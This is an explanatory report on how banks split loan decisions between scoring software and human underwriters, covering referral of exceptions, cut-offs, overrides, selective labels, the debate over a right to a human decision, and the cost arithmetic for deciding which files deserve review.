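# Human Review of Exceptions in Automated Bank Loan Underwriting

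## How software and underwriters share loan decisions

Underwriting is deciding whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and on what terms. For most of banking's history, a loan officer did all of this by reading the application, asking about the applicant's job and debts, and making a judgment. For small, standardised loans, many lenders now leave most of this to software, which approves or refuses ordinary applications without anyone looking at the file. These are called straight-through decisions. Applications that the software or the bank's rules mark as unsuitable for a straight-through decision are called exceptions, and the bank refers them to a human underwriter.

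Volume explains much of the arrangement. Ally, the largest bank provider of car finance in the US, decided 15.5 million applications in 2025, according to Ally's *Annual Report 2025*. At fifteen minutes a file, reading them all would take more than 2,000 people working full time. If software settled 85 in every 100, a little over 300 people could read the rest. (The fifteen minutes and the 85 are assumptions for the sake of the sum, not Ally's figures.)

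### From scorecards to mortgage software

The oldest tool of this kind is the credit scorecard, a table that gives an applicant points for each answer on the form and each entry in the credit record, and adds them up. A bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks in the US, dated the first scorecards to more than fifty years earlier and described how they had spread to credit cards, car loans, mortgages and small business credit. *Scoring and Modeling* (FDIC, 2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's credit card manual for bank examiners, explains how scorecards are built; its text dates from March 2007. Statisticians take a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 who repaid, 1,000 who did not and about 750 whom the bank refused. They look for the answers that distinguish applicants who repaid from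 those who did not, and set the points accordingly. The OCC's bulletin also criticized some banks for applying scorecards to products or regions without checking that they worked there, and some staff for overriding scores too often.

In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from US lenders, each gave lenders a program that assessed mortgage applications. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector returned either an approval, which meant the company could buy the loan, or a referral to manual underwriting. *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality* (Rahman, 2024), which uses Fannie Mae's data on the program's decisions, reports that Desktop Underwriter handled close to 5 million applications in 2015. Until July 2017, the program applied undisclosed restrictions on top of its risk estimate, because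 poor data on income and debts had made that estimate unreliable. It approved only about half the applications in which debt payments took more than 45% of income, and roughly twice that share of those below the threshold. An update then removed the restrictions and the gap closed, so a large group of borrowers who would have been referred to manual underwriting got automatic approvals instead. Over the next two years, borrowers above the threshold did not fall behind on their loans noticeably more often than those below it.

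### One application, from form to answer

When a school caretaker asks a bank for $8,000 to buy a used van, the general pattern is much the same at every bank. The order of the steps varies, and some banks leave the costly checks until last.

The caretaker first types in their income, employer, rent and the amount they want to borrow. The software then fetches a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders, and looks up any records the bank already has of the caretaker as a customer.

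Identity and fraud checks come next. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the 2007 manual, lists the usual ones, such as matching the name to the address, verifying the social security number, and looking for a duplicate application. Many lenders also run a separate model that scores the chance of fraud.

Then the software applies the policy rules, which are fixed conditions that hold regardless of the score. A bank might refuse to lend to anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years, or never lend more than 120% of a vehicle's value. The bank chooses whether the software declines an application that breaks a rule or sends it to a person.

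The score comes next, and in its raw form it only ranks the caretaker against other applicants. To price the loan and forecast losses, the bank needs a default probability, which is the model's estimate of the chance that the caretaker will fail to repay. These estimates also need to be calibrated, so that about 10% of the loans given a 10% default probability do default. Calibration slips easily. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a given score, while the bank's own books show five in 20. The ranking may still be right, but a bank that relied on the chart would have five times the losses it planned for.

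Finally, the software compares the result with the cut-off, the score or default probability at which the decision changes. If the caretaker's result is well within the approval range and no earlier step has raised a flag, the software approves the loan and uses further rules to set the amount and interest rate. The money may arrive the same day. If the result is well outside that range, the software refuses the loan, and a US bank must then send the reasons in an adverse action notice. All other applications go to an underwriter.

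### Who sets the cut-offs

The bank's managers do, even where they have bought the model from someone else. The simplest way to see what they are choosing is a break-even sum. Suppose a loan like the caretaker's earns the bank $600 if the borrower repays and costs it $5,400 if the borrower defaults. With a default probability of p, lending breaks even when

(1 − p) × 600 = p × 5,400,

which gives p = 10%. Below that the bank makes money on average, above it the bank loses.

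According to the FDIC, managers set cut-off scores by weighing the revenue from a higher approval rate against the extra bad loans, and they often include marketing and customer service costs. A bank that wants to grow can lower its cut-off and accept the extra losses. It may use different cut-offs for different groups of customers, and it has to revisit them because a score loses predictive power as the economy shifts or the bank enters new markets.

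Some banks use a band of scores instead of a single cut-off, and a person reviews applications that fall within it. Others use two scores, commonly one built from the application and one from the credit bureau, and applicants who pass only one fall into a grey area. The FDIC advises these banks to track losses for each combination of scores and then adjust the cut-offs, which should shrink the grey area as the bank learns. The band's initial width depends on what a review costs and on whether the reviewer does any better than the score, which is harder to work out than the break-even point.

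### Why software passes a file to a person

A score close to the cut-off is one of several common reasons for a referral. The cases in this table are invented but typical.

| Reason for referral | A case | What the underwriter looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Score near the cut-off | The bank approves at 620 and refuses below 580. The applicant scores 604. | Anything recent that the score has missed, such as a debt paid off last week |
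| Thin credit file | A nurse of 23 has never borrowed, so the bureau holds almost nothing. | Rent payments, bank statements, the job contract |
| Irregular income | A roofer earns $9,000 in June and $1,000 in January. | Two years of tax returns, and savings to cover the winter |
| Conflicting documents | The form gives a monthly income of $5,200 and the payslip shows $4,300. | Overtime, a second job, a typing error or a lie |
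| Large amount | A dentist with an excellent score wants $400,000 to buy a practice. | The practice's accounts, and what the bank could recover |
| Policy exception | A customer of twenty years wants 125% of a car's value where the rule allows 120%. | Savings or other strengths that justify breaking the rule |
| Fraud flag | The credit report carries an alert because a thief stole the applicant's wallet. | Proof that the applicant is who they claim to be |
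| Applicant's request | The software refused a woman over a court judgment against someone with the same name. | The court record |

The score itself is the problem in only a few of these cases. The dentist's score may be as reliable as any the software produces, but the bank wants a person to review the application because so much money is at stake. For the nurse, the software has too little data. New sources of data can reduce the number of cases like the nurse's without human help. In 2004, Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, introduced a score that uses rent, utility bills and current account activity for people whose bureau file has too little data for the standard score.

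The fraud flag is also different because US law limits what the lender may do with it. According to the FDIC, a lender cannot refuse credit because a credit report carries a fraud alert, and must instead verify the applicant's identity by specified methods. The lender therefore cannot avoid this check by automatically refusing the application.

In the FDIC's manual, "exception" refers more narrowly to an approved loan that breaks the bank's lending policy. Examiners want banks to count these loans because violations that look harmless in a single file can add up to a much riskier set of loans. A rising count suggests that standards have slipped. A count of zero is also suspicious, because the policy may be too vague for any loan to break.

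### A month of 10,000 applications

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 consumer loan applications in a month. Software approves 6,000 and refuses 2,500. The bank refers the other 1,500 to its underwriters, who approve 900 and refuse 600.

An approval is wrongful if the borrower later defaults, and a refusal is wrongful if the applicant would have repaid. In this sense, "wrongful" describes only what happened or would have happened, and doesn't imply that anyone was careless or broke the law.

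If the 6,000 automatic approvals have an average default probability of 4%, and the model is well calibrated, about 240 of them will be wrongful approvals. If the 2,500 automatic refusals have an average default probability of 30%, about 750 of these applicants would have defaulted and 1,750 would have repaid, so seven in ten of the refusals were wrongful by the definition above. Lending to the whole group would still have lost the bank $3 million. At the earlier figures of $600 earned per good loan and $5,400 lost per bad one, the good loans would have earned $1.05 million and the bad ones would have cost $4.05 million. A sensible cut-off can therefore refuse many people who would have repaid, and the bank would like to know which ones they are.

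Within a couple of years the bank will be able to identify most of its 240 wrongful approvals, but it will never be able to identify its wrongful refusals, because nobody can repay or default on a loan they did not get. This is the problem of selective labels, in which repayment data exist only for loans that the bank granted. In the example month, the 6,900 approved applications will eventually be labeled "repaid" or "defaulted". The 3,100 refused applications will never get a label, so the next model will learn only from the 6,900.

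Lenders have two ways to make up for the missing repayment data on applicants they refused. The more common is reject inference, in which statisticians assume how those applicants would have behaved and add the guesses to the data. The FDIC treats this as the practical choice because lending to people the bank would otherwise refuse, just to improve a model, costs too much. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, a summary for bank staff, describes high-volume lenders that did so anyway, approving every applicant for a brief period but setting low limits for those they would normally have refused. Reject inference is cheap, but it is only as good as its assumptions. Approving everyone shows how these applicants actually repay, but only on small credit limits, and someone who repays $300 might not have repaid $8,000.

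### Overrides in both directions

An override is a human decision that goes against the software's recommendation. Approving someone below the cut-off score is a low-side override, and refusing someone above it is a high-side override. The FDIC also sorts overrides by reason. The underwriter may have learned something that the score leaves out, managers may have written a special rule for certain kinds of application, or the underwriter may trust their own judgement over the model's.

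The usual measures of overrides divide by everyone on the relevant side of the cut-off, including applicants whose files no underwriter opened, which can make overrides look rare. Suppose a bank refers 1,500 applicants to underwriters and keeps a single nominal cut-off inside the referral band, with 700 of them scoring above it and 800 below. The underwriters refuse 140 of the 700 and approve 340 of the 800.

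- High-side override rate: 140 out of 6,700 applicants above the cut-off, or 2.1%.
- Low-side override rate: 340 out of 3,300 below it, or 10.3%.
- Overall override rate: 480 out of 10,000, or 4.8%.
- Share of the files they actually read in which the underwriters went against the software: 480 out of 1,500, or 32%.

Someone who saw only the 4.8% would think the underwriters hardly ever disagreed with the model. The choice of measure matters because supervisors watch override rates. A question-and-answer page on BankersOnline confirms, as industry hearsay rather than a written rule, that OCC examiners scrutinize a lender more closely for possible discrimination when its overrides pass 10%. This bank is well under 10% on one measure and just over it on another.

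Regulators are generally wary of overrides. The FDIC argues that if a scoring system predicts losses well, a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off at all. That is fair, but it depends on the system predicting losses well, and selective labels make that hard to check. The bank will find out how the 340 low-side approvals turn out but will learn nothing about the 140 people its underwriters refused against the software's advice, so it can catch an underwriter who is too generous far more easily than one who is too strict. The underwriters also picked the 340 out of 800, presumably for good reasons, so good repayment among them would not mean that the other 460 would have repaid. The FDIC's manual concedes that judgement layered on top of a model can seriously compromise later attempts to test the model.

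### How much lending runs without a person in 2026

Both the models and the paperwork have changed since 2007. Many lenders now use machine learning. Unlike a scorecard, which adds up points from a short list, this software finds its own combinations of warning signs in a large set of past loans. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, met 13 banks between May and August 2025 and summarised the meetings in *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring, often alongside their older models, and none let a model keep learning once it was in use. None used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to score borrowers. The banks said this was because of development time, cost and doubts about whether they could trust it.

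Language models are better suited to the step before scoring, where payslips, bank statements and company accounts are turned into figures. Banks publish little about how widely they use them for this. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey that covers far more than lending. Lugo (2026), in *Banks are using AI to review loans*, quotes an accounting adviser who sees banks using AI to refresh credit scores, update property values and match terms within loan documents, though the article is about reserves for bad loans, not new lending. The risk of a wrong input giving a wrong score is an old one. If the software misreads a payslip, the file can show a false income but otherwise look in order, and such files pass without human review.

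Online lenders report the highest shares of loans made without human involvement. Upstart, a US company whose models assess borrowers for banks, credit unions and investors, reports in its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) that 91% of loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 were fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. This is a share of loans made, which can differ a good deal from the share of applications decided by software. In the example month, software decided 85% of applications and accounted for 6,000 of the 6,900 loans, or 87%. If the underwriters had approved only 300 of their 1,500 files, the automated share of loans would have been 95%, though they would have reviewed just as many files. Upstart still spent $100.1 million in the first half of 2026 on verifying borrowers and servicing loans, much of it on staff.

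The fully automated share falls quickly as loans get larger. On its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Upstart said it fully automated just over a quarter of its home loans. OppFi, which makes small loans to people banks tend to turn away, had an "auto-approval rate" of 79% in the last quarter of 2025, according to its chief executive. PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations* takes this to mean that software approved nearly four in five applications. That would be a surprisingly high approval rate for these borrowers, so the figure more likely means that about four in five approvals were automatic.

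Banks are more cautious, at least with businesses. deBanked's *Only 10% of Banks Have a Credit-Scoring System* reports that 10% of US banks surveyed can use scores to automate even part of some small business lending. Only 3% let the system approve a loan by itself, and fewer than 1% would let it approve one of $250,000. In the UK, Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that just 2% of the AI uses in the Bank of England's survey made decisions with full autonomy, but that figure covers everything financial firms do with AI, so it is weak evidence about loans in particular.

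The ECB's 13 banks said AI supports human decisions, except on small retail loans. One slide describes those loans as "sometimes" automated and another as "often", and public evidence on European banks is rarely more precise. Staff gave more attention to larger loans, riskier applicants and more complex products. All of this is the banks' own account, and they disagreed on what keeping a human in the loop means. At some banks, it meant only that staff would explain the decision to a customer who asked.

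## Four views on where people belong in automated lending

The 13 banks that met the ECB disagreed about what a "human in the loop" is, partly because people want one for different reasons. A risk manager wants someone to catch the software's mistakes, and an applicant wants someone to listen. Most of the debate falls under four views. The table applies them to the earlier example of a bank with 10,000 applications a month.

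| View | 6,000 clear approvals | 1,500 doubtful files | 2,500 clear refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide the exceptions | Software | An underwriter | Software |
| Software decides difficult loans too | Software | Software | Software |
| A person stands behind refusals | Software | Software may approve, but only a person may refuse | A person, at least if the applicant objects |
| Oversight of the system | Software, if it passes review as a whole | A person, if tests show that people help | Software, if it passes review as a whole |

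### People decide the exceptions

This is roughly how lenders with automated systems already work, and the main argument for it is that underwriters have limited attention. Spending fifteen minutes on each of the 1,500 doubtful files takes 375 hours. Spreading those hours over all 10,000 applications would leave just over two minutes for each, and most of that time would go to files with an obvious answer.

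The other argument is that unusual cases need context. Software compares an applicant with past borrowers using the data fields it has. Those fields can show that someone sued the applicant, but not that the lawsuit was a dispute with a builder over a bathroom. Economists call this kind of knowledge soft information because it is hard to put into a data field.

Tian Lu, who studies information systems at Arizona State University, argues for strict limits on when people may override lending software. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu describes a system in which "the algorithm anchors routine decisions" and people act within rules that the bank can audit. The bank would decide in advance who may override the software and when, and would regularly check how overrides change the number of wrongful approvals and refusals. Lu bases this on a field experiment with loan evaluators.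 The software was already very accurate, and people improved on it in a fairly small set of cases where its stated reasons didn't fit together. Evaluators who disagreed with it too often made the results worse.

That supports leaving some decisions to people, but it does not fully support the usual way of choosing which ones. Lu's evaluators saw the software's recommendation and noticed that something was wrong. A bank that refers only flagged files relies on its software to detect such problems.

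An older study makes a bolder claim for loan officers. Wang, in *Should credit checks be automated?*, used records from 2010 to 2013 on about 32,000 borrowers from a Chinese lender that made unsecured cash loans. Its officers read the whole file, including references, notes and photographs, then chose how much to lend. Wang calculated how much profit an algorithm would have made using only the hard data, more than 700 items per borrower. The lender paid its officers about $11 a loan, and on average they added just over $35 a loan in profit compared with the algorithm, though some of them lost money. The comparison favored the algorithm because Wang fitted it to the borrowers' actual repayments, which no lender could have known at the time.

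The advantage of hindsight makes the result harder to dismiss, but it doesn't make up for a crude model, and machine learning has improved a lot since. The officers also set the amount on every loan, so the study is better evidence on the value of soft information than on reserving human review for exceptions.

Automation may also make it harder for underwriters to learn the job. Thomas (2026), in *Banking has an AI blind spot*, warns that banks are rushing into AI while playing down basic banking education for new staff, executives and boards. Underwriters have usually learned on ordinary files, and a trainee who sees only odd ones may never learn to recognize an ordinary one.

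### Software decides the difficult loans too

People who hold this view think the usual arrangement is a mistake because it gives the hardest files to human underwriters, who are least able to handle them. Their main evidence is a randomised experiment in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021), in which software made more profitable car loans than underwriters did. The published version of the paper gives two likely reasons, one about capacity and one about incentives.

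A complicated file has many parts that affect each other. The roofer with seasonal income may also have a large deposit, an old car to trade in and two credit cards near their limits, and may want a six-year loan. An underwriter can keep only a few of these facts in mind at once and may weigh them differently on a busy Friday, while software weighs them the same way every time.

Incentives are a problem because the bank's interests and the loan officer's can differ, which economists call an agency problem. Suppose the bank pays an officer $50 for each loan made, and an applicant has a 15% default probability. With the same profit and loss per loan as in the earlier break-even sum, the bank can expect to lose $300 on this one:

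0.85 × 600 − 0.15 × 5,400 = −300.

The officer still gets the $50. Most officers wouldn't knowingly approve a bad loan for that, but a doubtful file always contains some reason to say yes, and near the cut-off one generous reading is enough to change the decision. The bank could change how it pays officers instead of taking the decision away from them, but that would not ease the capacity problem.

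In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024), a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues on moral and legal grounds that people should have a right to demand an AI decision where AI does better than people, and that the law should sometimes forbid human intervention. One precedent comes from aviation, where planes may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Lobel objects that critics list AI's failures without asking how often people fail at the same job. A fair comparison would cover present performance, scale, opacity, how easily anyone can trace a failure, the prospects for improvement, and who is liable.

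That list is reasonable, and lenders could fill in much of it, but Lobel doesn't do so for lending. The main banking example is a JPMorgan Chase program that interprets commercial loan agreements, which is a different task from predicting whether someone will repay. The right also applies only where the software is better, and whether it is better at judging difficult loans is in dispute. Khoei, a researcher at the University of Kentucky, lists studies that support Lobel's view. They found that automated underwriting is faster without more defaults, discriminates less, and reaches riskier borrowers without higher default rates.

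Among lenders, Upstart comes closest to this view, but its figures also show that the last few files are hard to automate. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's loan count rose from 188,149 to 428,056, while the fully automated share stayed at 91%. The number of loans that needed Upstart staff to step in therefore also more than doubled, from about 17,000 to about 38,500. Some of those staff may only have been checking documents, so this doesn't show that Upstart needed human judgement about credit.

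Many banks expect to move the same way. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports research by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft in which 76% of banks expected AI to make decisions autonomously, while their governance of AI lagged behind. SAS and Microsoft sell AI to banks, and the banks reported expectations rather than plans. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged in their slides that complete automation risks losing human expertise.

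### A person behind every refusal

Supporters of this view argue that if an applicant is about to lose a house purchase or a van they need for work, the bank owes them a chance to explain themselves to a person who can change the decision. This argument doesn't depend on people predicting defaults better than software does.

People in this debate often cite the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one official chose to look into it. A woman refused a loan because of a namesake's court judgment is in the same position. She knows what is wrong with her file but has no way to tell the software.

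How much work this would add depends on which refusals a person has to read. In the example month, fifteen minutes on each of the 2,500 automatic refusals would take 625 hours, on top of the 375 that underwriters already spend on referrals. If a person read only the refusals that applicants objected to, and one in twenty objected, the extra work would be about 31 hours. The weakness of this second approach is that the people who object will tend to be confident and well informed, while many others will assume the bank must be right.

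In *The Right to Contest AI*, law professors Kaminski and Urban (2021) name loan decisions among the uses of AI that worry them. US proposals mostly aim to regulate AI systems before anyone uses them. Kaminski and Urban also want individuals to have a right to challenge a decision, modelled on due process, the legal principle that people get notice and a chance to be heard.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes a statistical argument. A model depends on its sample of past borrowers, so adding one more borrower may change both the rule and the set of people it doesn't fit. When a mistake could do serious harm, the bank therefore shouldn't presume that the rule suits the applicant. The test has three parts: how individualized the decision is, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. Applicants don't have to prove that the model got them wrong. This matters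 in lending because nobody can prove that they would have repaid a loan they never got. A bank that applied the test would review a case much more carefully before refusing a mortgage to someone with little credit history than before refusing a store card with a $300 limit.

Other writers think human judgement has a value of its own. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that those who judge should be open to being judged themselves, as jurors are. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that this reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. They intend the argument to hold even if machines outperform people on every practical measure.

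It was written for criminal trials, and I doubt it carries over well to loans.

An underwriter may well know what it is like to need a loan, but approving one out of mercy may not help a borrower who can't repay it. Solove and Matsumi (2023) make an argument in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that applies more easily to lending. They say that people's poor decisions don't by themselves justify handing the task to machines, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations as well as prediction. Deciding whether to believe an applicant's account of a bad year is partly an emotional and moral judgment.

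### The dispute over a right to a human decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Scholars disagree about whether such a right makes sense. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of earlier human rights won acceptance for them through a moral claim, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The right to a human decision clearly has some political support in Europe, but its critics dispute the moral claim and the analysis of the problem.

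Huq (2020) makes the fullest case against the moral claim in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, first asks what the right could mean. People take part in every automated decision, because they choose the type of model, collect its data and tune it, and in a bank they also set the cut-off. If any human involvement were enough, the right would already be met for every applicant. It therefore has to mean that a person steps in after the software has classified the particular applicant. Its defenders then have to explain why the timing matters so much.

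Huq doesn't think accuracy can explain it. When people and software can both make a prediction, software usually makes fewer errors overall, and even courts promise only an acceptable error rate.

The applicant's wish to take part is a better reason to involve a person, since people value having their say even when it changes nothing. Huq replies that the law rarely protects participation for its own sake, and that even criminal defendants mostly speak through a lawyer. A human decision doesn't guarantee dignity either. The official may be rushed or dislike the applicant, and will hear about the applicant's failings. Some applicants would surely prefer filling in a form to explaining their debts in person.

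Some defenders say that people give reasons and treat each case individually, while software only generalises. Huq answers that people generalise too, and that their reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a model's. The last argument is that automated decisions may strengthen large organisations against individuals. Huq shares that concern but doubts that individuals using a right separately would do much about it.

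Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The software would have to produce calibrated default probabilities, be trained on sound data, and meet the industry's usual standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with Huq and suggests that people who now want human decisions from government may in time ask for AI ones.

Huq was writing about governments, whereas someone refused by one bank can try another, which weakens the claim to a hearing. But lenders draw on the same credit bureaus, so a wrong record can follow an applicant from bank to bank, which strengthens the claim. Huq also accepts that software is the wrong tool when there is too little past data or when a decision has an ethical side. There may well be too little data on the nurse who has never borrowed, which leaves Huq closer to the usual division of work than to Lobel.

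In the most recent contribution, *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the reasons people give for this right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all counts. Adam-Prassl is still sympathetic to the right's purpose and proposes more human involvement elsewhere, "before, after, and above the loop". For a bank, that could mean having people decide whether to use a model at all, having people hear challenges, and having managers monitor the results.

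### Oversight of the system

A right to human review does little good if the review is superficial. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that the GDPR comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of a review afterward. A reviewer might reconsider the whole application or just check that the software ran properly and click "confirm".

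Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that even sincere attempts at review mostly fail. Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government software. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two disputed US risk-prediction tools, one for criminal justice and one for child protection. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that staff may depart from the software's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement, as Washington State does when agencies use facial recognition for important decisions.

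All of them are supposed to combine software's consistency with a person's sense of the individual case. Green's first objection is that they assume people can do this job, when most of the research suggests that people can't do it reliably. The second, which follows from the first, is that the safeguard does harm by making faulty software look safe. Officials who believe that a reviewer will catch the errors can approve software that they would otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

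Green would require a government agency to justify in writing why software suits the decision, and to show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the case, and the agency couldn't use the software without approval. Software that is untrustworthy or badly suited to the task would be rejected, even if the agency planned to have someone oversee it. Green doesn't conclude that software should decide alone, or that governments should ban it.

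Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have also begun to fear that staff will stop noticing mistakes by models that are usually right. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, a University of Michigan news item, quotes Green on a simpler cause, that reviewers often have many cases and little time. Huq was less worried in 2020. He saw no strong evidence that people over-trust machine learning in particular, and thought frequent audits could deal with any over-trust. Lu's experiment is also some evidence against Green's view, since the evaluators caught some errors when the lender showed them the software's reasons.

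Green notes that much of the analysis applies outside government. The remedy needs some adapting for banks, because no public vote decides which scorecard a bank may use. The nearest equivalents are the bank's own independent checkers and its supervisors.

Oversight is weakest on wrongful refusals because the bank observes repayment only on loans it approves (the problem of selective labels). An audit built on repayment records would miss most of the people whom the right to a hearing is meant to protect. Even a good audit would count Catherine Taylor's case as one error within a tolerable rate and leave it uncorrected. Appeals could fill part of the gap. If a human reviewer reverses a refusal and the applicant then repays, the bank learns something about its model that its ordinary data would not have shown.

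### Where the views agree, and what would settle the rest

Nobody in this debate wants a person to read every application, and nobody objects much to software approving the easy ones. The disagreement is over doubtful files and refusals. The papers agree more about evidence than their titles suggest. Lobel wants automation only where it beats people, Lu wants regular checks on overrides, Huq wants software that meets a standard, and Green wants proof before anyone relies on a reviewer.

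No experiment can show whether a refused applicant is owed a hearing. Someone who believes it strongly enough will want one even if it never changes an outcome. Most of the remaining disagreement comes down to five factual questions:

1. Does software know its own weak cases? Referring exceptions to people helps only if the files it marks as doubtful are the ones it would get wrong. A confident mistake goes straight through.
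2. Do people do better than software on those files? If they don't, referral adds cost and delay, and only the argument about hearings is left to defend it.
3. Do reviewers stay alert? Green's case depends on the answer being mostly no, and Lu's on its being yes under the right conditions. If reviewers drift into agreeing with the software, a person behind every refusal is just a signature.
4. Is human review fair? A reviewer can rescue an applicant whom the model misjudged, but can also save the benefit of the doubt for people who seem familiar.
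5. Do errors in unread loans come to light? Every one of the four views leaves thousands of approvals a month that nobody has looked at, so each of them needs some other way to find the bad ones.

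## Whether software can pick out the cases it will get wrong

To refer the right files to its underwriters, a bank needs a reliable measure of uncertainty and a rule for how much uncertainty justifies a review. The rule takes only simple arithmetic, but a reliable measure is harder to get because a model can give a very low default probability to an applicant with a forged payslip.

### When a review pays for itself

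Suppose the software gives an applicant a default probability of p. If the bank approves the loan, the mistake it risks is a default, which costs L, so the expected cost of error is pL. If it refuses, it risks turning away someone who would have repaid and losing a profit of M, so the expected cost is (1 − p)M. Software with a sensible cut-off picks whichever is smaller, and that smaller amount is what the bank still expects to lose through error. A review costs c, counting staff time and delay, and removes a share r of the expected loss. The bank should refer the file when

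r × the smaller of pL and (1 − p)M > c.

Take a loan on which a default costs the bank $5,000, a good borrower brings in $800, and a review costs $40. Approving and refusing have the same expected cost when 5,000p = 800(1 − p), which gives p = 13.8%. (The caretaker's loan had a thinner margin, so its break-even point was lower, at 10%.) If a reviewer removes 10% of the expected cost of error, the sums come out like this:

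| Default probability | Software's choice | Expected cost of error | What a review saves | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Approve | $250 | $25 | No |
| 8% | Approve | $400 | $40 | Break-even |
| 13.8% | Either | $690 | $69 | Yes |
| 30% | Refuse | $560 | $56 | Yes |
| 50% | Refuse | $400 | $40 | Break-even |
| 70% | Refuse | $240 | $24 | No |

So the bank should refer applicants whose default probability is between 8% and 50%. This band extends about 6 points below the break-even and 36 above it, because each extra point of default probability adds $50 to the expected cost of approving but takes only $8 off the expected cost of refusing. A bank that reviews only applicants within five points of its cut-off would therefore refuse many people whose files were worth reading. The 2,500 applicants whom software refused in the example month had an average default probability of 30%, well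 inside the band.

These results depend heavily on r, which banks usually don't know. If r is 5%, reviewing even the file at the break-even point saves only $34 and costs $40, so no case is worth referring. On this loan, r has to be at least 5.8% for any review to pay for itself.

Loan size also affects whether a review is worthwhile. If the loan is four times as large, and L and M grow with it, a reviewer who removes only 5% of the cost earns back a $40 review whenever the probability of default is between 4% and 75%. A bank might therefore send the dentist's $400,000 application to a person despite an excellent score. But large loans take longer to review, and if the cost of a review also quadruples, no application is worth referring, just as with the smaller loan.

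A reviewer also wrongly overturns some of the software's correct decisions, so r is a net figure, and the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues suggests that it can be negative. It should be highest where the underwriter can find out something the model lacks, for instance by phoning the roofer about next summer's contracts, and close to zero where the underwriter just rereads the same credit report. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that when the human's information largely duplicates the machine's, the two together never do better than the better of them alone, whatever the machine's ability, and automation is the better choice as soon as the machine predicts better than the human.

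Most banks also have a fixed number of underwriters, so they can't buy unlimited reviews at $40 each. They should review the files with the largest savings until the underwriters' time runs out, which has the same effect as raising c. If r is 10% and only files that save more than $60 enter the queue, the band shrinks to between 12% and 25%. Charusaie and Samadi proved in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) that finding the best fixed rule under a review budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The problem resembles packing a knapsack with items of different weights and values, where the items are types of applicant. It becomes much easier if the bank may refer a random share of one type, and in a queue of thousands of small loans the difference hardly matters.

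### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow derived an earlier form of this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines. The machine may decline to answer at a fixed cost of c, a wrong answer costs 1, and a right answer costs nothing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two possible answers, which is to decline whenever the probability of either one lies between c and 1 − c. The referral rule reduces to this when L and M are both 1 and the reviewer removes all of the expected error. If c is 0.2, the machine declines when the probability is between 20% and 80%. If c is more than 0.5, the machine never declines, because guessing has a lower expected cost. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) covers this limit and the many later variants of the rule.

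To apply Chow's rule, the machine only has to place each case on the right side of the two thresholds. In the loan example, it would refer neither an applicant with a true default probability of 1% nor one with a probability of 5%. The bank still needs the exact figure to set the interest rate, but for referral, calibration matters most near the thresholds of 8% and 50%. The cost of referring a case can also vary, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). This suits lending, where two years of a roofer's tax returns take longer to read than a nurse's payslip.

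Chow's rule does not account for whether the person who receives the case gets it right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds this for AI agents that can pass work up to a more senior agent. An agent that has finished its own work should pass the case on when its chance of being right is below q − c/E, where q is the senior agent's chance of being right, c is the cost of a review, and E is the cost of an error. If a review costs a quarter as much as an error, a perfect reviewer should get every case where the agent's chance of being right is below 75%, and a reviewer who is right nine times in ten should get only those below 65%.

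Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested referring ambiguous cases to human reviewers on 15 public data sets. One covered 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, of whom 22% defaulted. They assumed that a missed default costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and a review half as much as a false alarm. On the Taiwanese data, referral cut the expected cost by 13.6% compared with a well-chosen single cut-off.

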